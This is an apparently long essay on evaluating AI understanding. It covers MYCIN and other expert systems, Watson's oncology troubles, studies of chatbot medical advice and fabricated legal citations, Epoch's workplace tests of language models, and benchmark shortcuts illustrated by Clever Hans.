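Most of the rules were uncertain, and MYCIN handled this with certainty factors, numbers that measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Suppose a rule says that fever and a stiff neck point to meningitis with a strength of 0.7, but the symptoms themselves have a certainty of only 0.8, perhaps because the doctor was unsure about the neck. The program multiplies the two numbers and gets 0.56. If a second rule, using other evidence, supports meningitis at 0.4, it closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty. The gap is 0.44, so the total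 becomes 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736. Each further supporting rule closes part of the gap that is left, so the total can't exceed 1, as it could with simple addition. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

The result looks like a probability, but it does not mean that 74% of such patients have meningitis. The builders had asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew the premise. If *P*(*h*) is the probability of a conclusion before the evidence and *P*(*h*|*e*) the probability after it, the certainty factor roughly corresponds to

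(*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*)).

Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half of the doubt, so its factor is 0.5. But the specialists also gave higher numbers to diseases that would be dangerous to miss, so the factors reflected both likelihood and danger. The builders later conceded that their attempt to justify the scheme from probability theory was flawed.

The arithmetic also counted overlapping evidence twice. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, but the program combined them as if they were unrelated. Enough weak rules could make any conclusion rate as almost certain, since 21 rules that each contribute 0.2 combine to give 0.99. The builders reduced the problem by grouping related evidence in single rules. They also found that the advice did not depend on precise values, and that specialists needed no more than four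 or five levels of strength.

### Reasons on request

A doctor could type WHY in response to any question from MYCIN. When the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It then listed the facts already established, including that the organism was a Gram-negative rod, and printed the rest of the rule: if the infection was not caught in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli*. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN printed the next goal up, which was to determine the organism's identity, and the rule that needed the category.

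The HOW command traced the reasoning in the other direction. When the user asked how the program had established the organism's use of oxygen, the program cited rule 27 and the certainty factors. When asked the same about the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

MYCIN's builders wrote every rule from a library of 60 components, each with an English phrase that had blanks to fill in. The program kept a record of its goals and the rules it had tried, so it could answer WHY by moving up the record and HOW by moving down it. SHRDLU had answered "why" questions in a similar way. MYCIN's answers read like a doctor's reasons because specialists had supplied the rules and the builders had joined them with phrases people use when they argue a case, such as "it has already been established that".

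MYCIN's explanations accurately reported which rules the program had used, whereas a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may not be accurate. But a doctor can usually give the reason behind a rule, and MYCIN could only print the rule.

### The 1979 trial

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, had given encouraging results, but it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the next evaluation, which was designed to be blinded. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten patients from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with one to three viral infections and at least one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial infection. The researchers compiled a detailed summary of each patient's history,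 examination and laboratory results up to the start of treatment.

MYCIN and eight people prescribed treatment from the same case summaries. The people were five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and they could consult any book and take as long as they liked. With the treatment each patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

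Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, acted as judges. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a uniform format, and the judges did not know that a computer had written any of them.

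| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
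| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best-rated specialist, so the trial is good evidence that it performed at the specialists' level, but not that it surpassed the best of them. The student's low score shows that the ratings reflected skill. By contrast, the judges who tried to pick out PARRY could not tell a program answering at random from a patient.

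The judges rejected more than a third of every specialist's prescriptions too, so MYCIN's score of 65% does not mean that it was wrong about a third of the time. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many or most of the judges preferred a combination of drugs. In one of the three, the judges split evenly. MYCIN was also sparing with drugs. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

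Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases their study's main limitation, though they reported that tests on several hundred others had confirmed the program's competence. In the 1984 book, the builders wrongly described the ten cases as "randomly selected". The physician had picked them for difficulty and variety, and all ten patients had infectious meningitis, the disease for which the team had just written rules.

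### INTERNIST-1 and the published cases

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered a much broader field, general internal medicine. After 15 person-years of work, it had profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains that each finding in a profile has two numbers. One rates how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the other how often patients with the disease have it. Jaundice, for example, adds 4 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, and its absence subtracts 7. A disease also loses points for important findings it cannot explain.

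The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors, the other diseases that would explain the same findings. It accepted the leading disease once that disease was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest competitor, or immediately if there were no competitors. It then set aside the findings that disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could find several diseases in one patient.

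The researchers tested the program on cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case, a visiting or staff expert discussed a difficult patient before a pathologist revealed the diagnosis. The program received only the findings available to the discussant. The 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses, of which the program got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. These totals include tentative diagnoses, in which the correct disease headed a list. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while each group of doctors named 13.

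Those results are impressive for a scoring scheme that its developers called simple and ad hoc. But the researchers had begun with 42 cases. They read the published diagnoses first and dropped the 23 cases that involved a major disease missing from INTERNIST-1's profiles, reasoning that it was unfair to test the program on a disease it could not name. That is reasonable for testing the method, but a hospital can't turn patients away because their disease is missing from a database. Even with a perfect score on the remaining cases, INTERNIST-1 would have found every major diagnosis in only 19 of the original 42.

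Miller and colleagues reported that the program's most common fault, with six occurrences, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it concluded that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and used this to explain the patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. Its profile of the disease listed causes and effects together, without marking which was which.

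In another case, INTERNIST-1 could not distinguish pressure on the patient's stomach by the pancreas from pressure by the liver, and it diagnosed a liver tumour when the patient had pancreatitis. It also did not represent time, so it treated symptoms that had appeared one after another as a single list, and it could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

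### The case that knowledge was enough

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, drew the most ambitious conclusions from work of this kind. He had helped build DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical structures from laboratory measurements. In the *Foreword* to the MYCIN book, Newell calls MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems" but adds that its own laboratory preferred to give DENDRAL the credit. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Feigenbaum also coined the term "knowledge engineering" for turning what an expert knows into a form a program can use.

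Feigenbaum argued that an expert's power comes mainly from knowledge of the subject, and only secondarily from general methods of reasoning. Much of that knowledge consists of rules of thumb that no textbook contains, but a patient interviewer can draw them out. A program can then apply them to every case without omitting a rare disease or skipping a step, and anyone can copy the program. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book about a Japanese computing project, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck predicted that machines would make expert knowledge widely available and change the economy as a result.

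MYCIN supported this argument. Its reasoning method was so simple that it surprised even its builders, yet the judges faulted its prescriptions no more often than those of specialists. The team also removed its medical rules and kept the rest as EMYCIN, a general system for building other programs. With new rules, EMYCIN interpreted tests of lung function and advised engineers on structural analysis. That new rules could produce a competent adviser in another field suggests that the skill did not lie in the reasoning method. Companies were soon using expert systems too, including XCON, which configured computer orders.

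The argument supports the conclusion that a program with enough of an expert's rules can perform as well as the expert on the problems those rules cover, but not that the program has the rest of the expert's knowledge. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves described experts who, when an interviewer read their rules back to them, objected that the rules did not hold once you had seen enough patients.

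### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, found a gap in the system when he built GUIDON, a program meant to tutor medical students using MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours a child's teeth. MYCIN did not contain this explanation, so GUIDON could not teach it.

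A doctor who knows the reason for a rule can also judge when to break it. Doctors avoid giving children tetracycline because it stains their teeth, but they would give it to a child who might die without it. A program that has only the rule can't make that exception unless somebody has written it in advance.

Clancey found the same gap throughout the rules. One rule linked steroids to meningitis caused by certain bacteria. A student who typed WHY when MYCIN asked about steroids would learn that this rule used the answer. MYCIN could not explain that steroids weaken the immune system, letting bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Its rules also did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

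The order of the questions could be misleading too. The program often considered one disease before another only because somebody had entered that rule first, but students might suppose it had a medical reason, as a doctor would. In other cases, the order reflected a rule author's knowledge. Some rules made the program check that the patient was over 17 before it asked about alcoholism, which spared doctors a silly question about a small child. The author had put one condition before the other, though a reader might credit the program with tact or common sense.

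Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or took so long to produce an explanation that they plainly had not been using it. Such reasons may make no difference in routine cases, which helps to explain how MYCIN did so well without them. But Clancey also found that doctors turned to causes when a finding was unusual or when they wanted to check that a diagnosis fitted everything they had seen. MYCIN had little need for that ability in a trial of prescriptions for meningitis patients.

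In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He decided that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### Cholera, a rusty car and the limits of a field

John McCarthy tested MYCIN on problems its builders had not expected. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he described most expert systems as "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually failed to recognise their own limitations. When he told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the course was finished.

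MYCIN could not have taken the fluid loss into account because its rules could not represent it. McCarthy pointed out that the program had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. He explained in another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, that it did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient, so it could not compare the time the antibiotic needed with the time the patient had left. It also accepted a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, from a male patient.

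McCarthy did not conclude that the program was useless, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. When an audience member pressed him on this point, in an exchange printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher who had worked at Stanford, collected more examples of brittleness. In one, a program for diagnosing skin diseases receives answers about a rusty car, including the reddish-brown spots on its body, and diagnoses measles. In another, a program approves a car loan for a teenager who claims to have held the same job for twenty years. The programs lacked basic knowledge that no specialist would think to mention to an interviewer, such as the fact that patients are not cars. These anecdotes do not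 show how often such failures happened in practice.

Lenat argued that people in an unfamiliar situation fall back on more general knowledge or compare it with something they know, whereas an expert system has only its specialised rules. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Feigenbaum came to agree with much of Lenat's explanation, and in 1987 they jointly argued that a program needs broad general knowledge to cope with the unexpected. They still thought the solution was to add more knowledge of the same explicit kind.

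The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, thought the remedy could not work. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that people follow rules mainly when they are beginners. With experience, they come to recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and see at once what to do. An expert who has to state rules for an interviewer goes back to the rules a beginner uses, so a program that applies them may become competent but will not become an expert.

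The brothers supported this with an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He had to add numbers read out to him at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move, and he still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong players do not need to reason consciously through every move, but it does not show that no program could do the same rapid recognition, or that experts need it in every field.

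The two medical trials point in different directions. INTERNIST-1 did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and clearly worse than the discussants, as the Dreyfuses would have predicted. MYCIN, which also relied on explicit rules, matched recognised experts. One likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Choosing drugs against a list of 120 organisms suits rules, and someone else had already examined the patient, decided which findings were worth recording and described them in the summary. The Dreyfuses considered that kind of noticing central to expertise.

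### What the builders had promised

MYCIN's builders could answer most of these criticisms by saying that they never promised more. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they list the conditions a problem should meet before anyone builds such a system for it, including a narrow scope and a limited vocabulary. They say they intended EMYCIN's generality to be "strongly bounded". Yu and colleagues recommended further study in a clinical setting and left open whether the program would affect patients' care. On this view, MYCIN should not be criticised for its handling of cholera, which was outside its intended specialty.

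The published evaluations largely support this reply, and those of INTERNIST-1 were even more cautious. The reply is harder to apply to Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whose expectations went well beyond a narrow field. The comparison with the surgeon also leaves out that a surgeon will usually send a patient with a toothache to a dentist, whereas MYCIN prescribed for cholera as readily as for meningitis. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the program's opening message, which offered advice on "an appropriate choice of infectious disease therapy", a much broader field than the blood infections and meningitis on which the team had concentrated.

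Users had to know the limits of MYCIN's competence, but these were mostly known only to its builders or described in their papers. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to physicians with little experience of particular infections, but those physicians were also the least likely to notice when a case fell outside its rules.

Nobody found out how often that would have happened, because the team never ran the hospital ward tests it had originally planned for MYCIN. It stopped developing the infectious-disease rules in 1978. Brittleness was only one obstacle to the program's use. Each consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which another computer in the same building could have answered, and the program ran only on expensive research machines. The builders admitted that they had been naive to expect doctors to adopt a program just because it performed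 well.

In 1993 Clancey said that if he could start again, he would give medical students the original MYCIN and some cases that showed what it could do. He would then challenge them to defeat it by choosing new cases from the clinic and explaining why it failed.

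## Systems in everyday use

MYCIN never reached the hospital wards, but other programs came into everyday use. There they met cases that no researcher had chosen and users who had not agreed to cooperate, and eventually somebody had to decide whether the program was worth its cost. But everyday use makes a poor experiment, because often nobody learns what the right answer was, there is seldom a comparison group, and the figures tend to come from the company that built or bought the system.

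### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, and customers sometimes ordered incompatible parts or left out essential ones. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) describes the problem from inside the company. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed production, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who coined "wishful mnemonic") then built an expert system to do it. Digital received the program in 1980 and called it XCON.

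XCON worked forwards from the order, unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backwards from a goal. XCON kept a record of the parts and the layout so far. Each rule described a type of partial layout and a step it allowed or required. An invented example is "If a disk drive has no controller and the cabinet has a free slot, add a controller and put it there." The program applied these rules one at a time until it had placed everything. It rarely had to undo a step, because most decisions in the task can be made in an order that leaves the later ones open.

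Late in 1979 six experts examined XCON's layouts for 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and traced the mistakes to 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. McDermott corrected the rules, after which the program got all 50 right. That second result is weak evidence of its accuracy, since the same orders had exposed the faults. Years of real orders were a better test. By 1986, according to a university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98% and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Two Digital employees, Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, put the return from XCON and its sister programs at over $40 million a year in 1989. Both dollar figures depend on a guess about what the company would have spent otherwise.

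Even at 98% accuracy, 1,600 of the 80,000 orders would have contained an error. A factory can tolerate that, because a technician who finds a cable too short can send for a longer one.

XCON needed constant maintenance. Polit gives its size as about 750 rules on delivery, 1,000 a year or so later and 2,500 by the time of writing. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counts 6,200 rules and reports that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen each working day. Digital's first maintenance team were mostly engineers with no training in AI or experience of the program's language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. In 1987 XCON still performed well but was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor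 in a new language designed to make changes easier.

By the working definition, XCON had a little understanding of its subject. It drew correct conclusions about orders nobody had seen before and detected when things did not fit. But when Digital brought out a new disk drive, a technician could read the manual, while XCON could do nothing with the drive until somebody wrote rules for it. Digital made money by combining the program's speed and thoroughness with people's ability to adapt, and it did not have to decide whether the program understood computers.

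### Why the market shrank

XCON's success helped start a boom that was over by the end of the 1980s. Brittleness and the cost of upkeep put customers off, but the collapse also had a cause unrelated to how much expert systems understood. Much of the money had gone into special computers for running Lisp, the language in which many AI programs were written, and these computers cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Around 1987 ordinary workstations became able to run Lisp about as well for much less, so the makers of the special machines would have been in trouble however well the programs worked.

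In 1995, the business researcher Grandon Gill published a study of what had happened to the best-known commercial expert systems of the early 1980s. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were thriving. Most of the losses occurred because users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, nobody had planned for maintenance, or the company had changed its priorities, rather than because of technical or economic failure. Gill studied only systems prominent enough to have been written about, so obscure ones may have failed for other reasons. Still, the collapse is weak evidence about what the programs could do. Companies also kept using rules inside ordinary software without calling them AI.

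### Watson, from the quiz show to the clinic

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and indirect hints. Watson first used a clue's grammar to identify the type of answer needed, then searched about 200 million pages of stored text and collected up to several hundred candidate answers. More than a hundred scoring methods rated each candidate, checking, for example, whether it was the right type of answer, whether the dates agreed, or how closely a passage containing it matched the clue. Watson combined these scores into a confidence level for each candidate, using weights learned from thousands of old clues with known answers. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate was high enough.

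Two mistakes from the match show how this differed from a person's way of answering. For one clue, contestants had to name the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904. Watson answered "leg". Eyser was missing a leg, so the search had found the right passage, but no scoring method picked out what was odd about the leg. For another clue, under the heading "U.S. Cities", they had to name a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago, but its very low confidence score correctly marked the answer as unreliable, and it had bet only $947.

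Within days of the win, IBM said it expected to sell medical products based on Watson in 18 to 24 months. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it was using Watson in its mission to "eradicate cancer". Treating cancer differed from answering quiz clues more than the publicity suggested. Watson had learned its weights from old clues with an answer key. Nobody has such a key for cancer treatment, because doctors never see how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

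The MD Anderson project ended badly. Auditors from the University of Texas System reported in 2016 that the hospital had spent more than $62 million, of which IBM had received about $39 million under a contract that began at $2.4 million. The tool was not in use with patients or connected to the hospital's new records system. The auditors examined contracts and payments, and warned readers not to take their findings as an opinion on the tool's scientific basis or capabilities, but journalists have often cited the audit as proof that Watson could not do the job. IBM maintained that the project was a success and that the hospital could have put the tool into use.

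Watson for Oncology was a separate product, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. In July 2018 the medical news site *STAT* reported that internal IBM presentations described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. According to the presentations, the errors arose because engineers and doctors had trained the program on a small number of invented patients, and it had learned the preferences of one or two specialists for each type of cancer.

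Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bleeding man was part of a test, not a real patient. IBM said it had improved the product in response to feedback, with 11 software releases in the past year, and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer tools. Neither reply contradicts the presentations' account of how the program learned, but they mean that the case is evidence of a dangerous gap in the program, not of harm to anyone.

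IBM could also cite a favourable study from a hospital in Bangalore, where Watson for Oncology and a panel of cancer specialists agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. The study counted a case as agreement if Watson either recommended the panel's treatment or listed it for consideration. Agreement with the panel's original decisions was 73%. It rose to 93% only after the panel reconsidered the disputed cases, some of them years later, when new treatments were available. Most such patients also have fairly standard cancers, on which any competent source will agree with the doctors. The blinded MYCIN trial, which used deliberately hard cases, was much smaller but more informative. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

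### Medical advice for the public

In the MYCIN trial the program received a prepared summary, but a member of the public who consults a chatbot has to decide what to include. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much depends on that step. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

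The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these situations. They assigned each person at random to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
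|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the participants who used a model named one, then a little under half of the control group did.

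The first three rows show where information was lost. Some of it never reached the chatbot. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 participants began with only part of the relevant information, of whom 7 added more later. A doctor would have asked for the rest. More was lost at the end, when at best about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition listed one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

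Some of the errors came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave part of an American telephone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number. The replies were fluent each time, and users without medical training had little basis for deciding which to trust. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

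Trained users run into related problems. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, though the system alone outperformed them in both cases. In another, doctors gained only slightly from using a language model that did better than them when it worked alone.

On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports the second claim only for naming a condition, because the groups did about equally well at deciding what to do. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the top row of the table, which shows that the models could name the condition when they had the facts, although they lacked much of the skill of a consultation.

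The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Only another trial with people can settle whether these models also ask better questions of a vague or frightened person. A second language model is not an adequate substitute for the people. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. The human participants were also healthy and were paid £2.25 to act a part. Real patients may be more careful about their own symptoms, or more upset.

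### Cases that never existed

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents showing that a passenger had not waited too long to sue the airline Avianca over an injured knee. The resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated what looked like extracts. He had also asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and was in the standard legal databases.

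A legal citation has a fixed form, with two parties, a volume, a series and a page number. A model trained on legal text learns that form, and the version of ChatGPT Schwartz used could not look anything up. It could therefore produce a correctly formatted citation whether or not the case existed. When a human lawyer gives a precise citation, it is good evidence that someone has read the case, because inventing one would be dishonest and easy to expose. Schwartz relied on that inference and told the court he had not believed the program could be fabricating cases. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation was not an independent check, because the process that invented the case could also produce a false confirmation.

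Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The ruling found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers were at fault for not checking the cases and for standing by them after Avianca and the court raised doubts. The system was also at fault because its output gave no sign that the cases were invented, but a lawyer could have looked up all six in a few minutes.

Others made the same mistake despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 509 cases in early November 2025, and by then Charlotin was adding several a day. Many involved people representing themselves. The database is good evidence that the error was widespread and persistent, but it cannot be used to calculate how often it happened, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble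 or how many false citations judges missed.

Connecting a model to a library of real cases helps, but at first it did not solve the problem. In 2024 researchers at Stanford tested research tools from the two largest legal publishers. The tools searched for documents before answering, but still gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Some of these answers cited a real case for something it did not hold. This error is harder to catch than an invented case because the reader has to open the real case and read it.

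Models have since improved a great deal. Mollick (2026), who had early access to Anthropic's latest public model, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weak spots are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe.

### Work that an employer would accept

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the first full round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no help. Staff then graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

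Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered. Epoch would have rejected each submission or sent it back for revision.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first. The failure bears on understanding because GPT-6 Astra could design the experiment, run it and write up the results without recognizing that the missing answers suggested a problem with the set-up.

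Epoch published another round on November 17. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's benchmark index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, had just reported a record for Fable 5.2 on that index. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer could not safely rely on them to check it.

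Epoch's scores cover a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff also set the standard. The models had only one attempt, which makes the test stricter than ordinary work, where a manager comments on a draft and gets a better one back. A model that failed might do well after one round of comments, but the scores do not show how often that would happen.

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a different kind of test, in which OpenAI had experts compare work by models and by experienced professionals without knowing which was which. The professionals won only narrowly. The models lost mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and less because of factual errors. The tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, but a large part of most jobs is working out what the task is. The models Epoch tested also did best on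 well-defined tasks.

Language models already do some work that people used to do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. A study of 5,172 customer-support agents, published in 2025 by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides stronger evidence of value. A software company gave its agents a language model that suggested replies. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

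The newest and least skilled agents gained the most, becoming faster and better. The most experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The model was far weaker than today's and could not have run the support desk alone. It had learned from earlier conversations which replies tended to work, and an agent who knew the product read each suggestion before deciding whether to send it.

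## Benchmarks and altered test questions

Grading real work by hand, as Epoch does, takes experts and time, so most comparisons between models rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. The computer checks only the answers, not how a system reached them, so a system can score well by using a shortcut. Researchers look for shortcuts by altering the questions so that the ability being tested still leads to the right answer but the suspected shortcut does not. In the formula for a passed test, they want to lower *s*, the chance of passing without the ability, without changing *a*, the chance of passing with it. Researchers used this method before computers existed, and the best-known early case was a test of a horse.

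### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse named Hans answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to read, add, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him in good faith, and Hans also answered questions from some other people, which seemed to rule out a trick.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing each of the horse's skills both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. In the second case, he tested reading with number cards that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum.

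| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 41 of 42 | 4 of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans had the same card in front of him in both conditions, so a horse that could read numbers would have done equally well in each. Pfungst also alternated the conditions, so tiredness could not explain the failures.

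To find out what Hans was using instead, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans gave 2 right answers out of 35 when he could not see the questioner. When the questioner stepped forward into view, Hans got 89% right with the blinders still on, so the blinders had not simply upset him. Earlier testers had used coverings that Hans could probably see around, and had wrongly concluded that he did not need to see anyone.

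Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question and raised their heads with a tiny jerk when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk. The questioners did not know they were doing it. Once Pfungst had learned the movement, he could make Hans tap any number he chose. Hans was very good at noticing small movements, but that was not the ability his admirers credited him with.

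### Headlines about reading

In January 2018 several news outlets reported that computers had overtaken people at reading. According to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a system built by the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on a Stanford test, just above the human score of 82.304. A Microsoft system scored 82.650.

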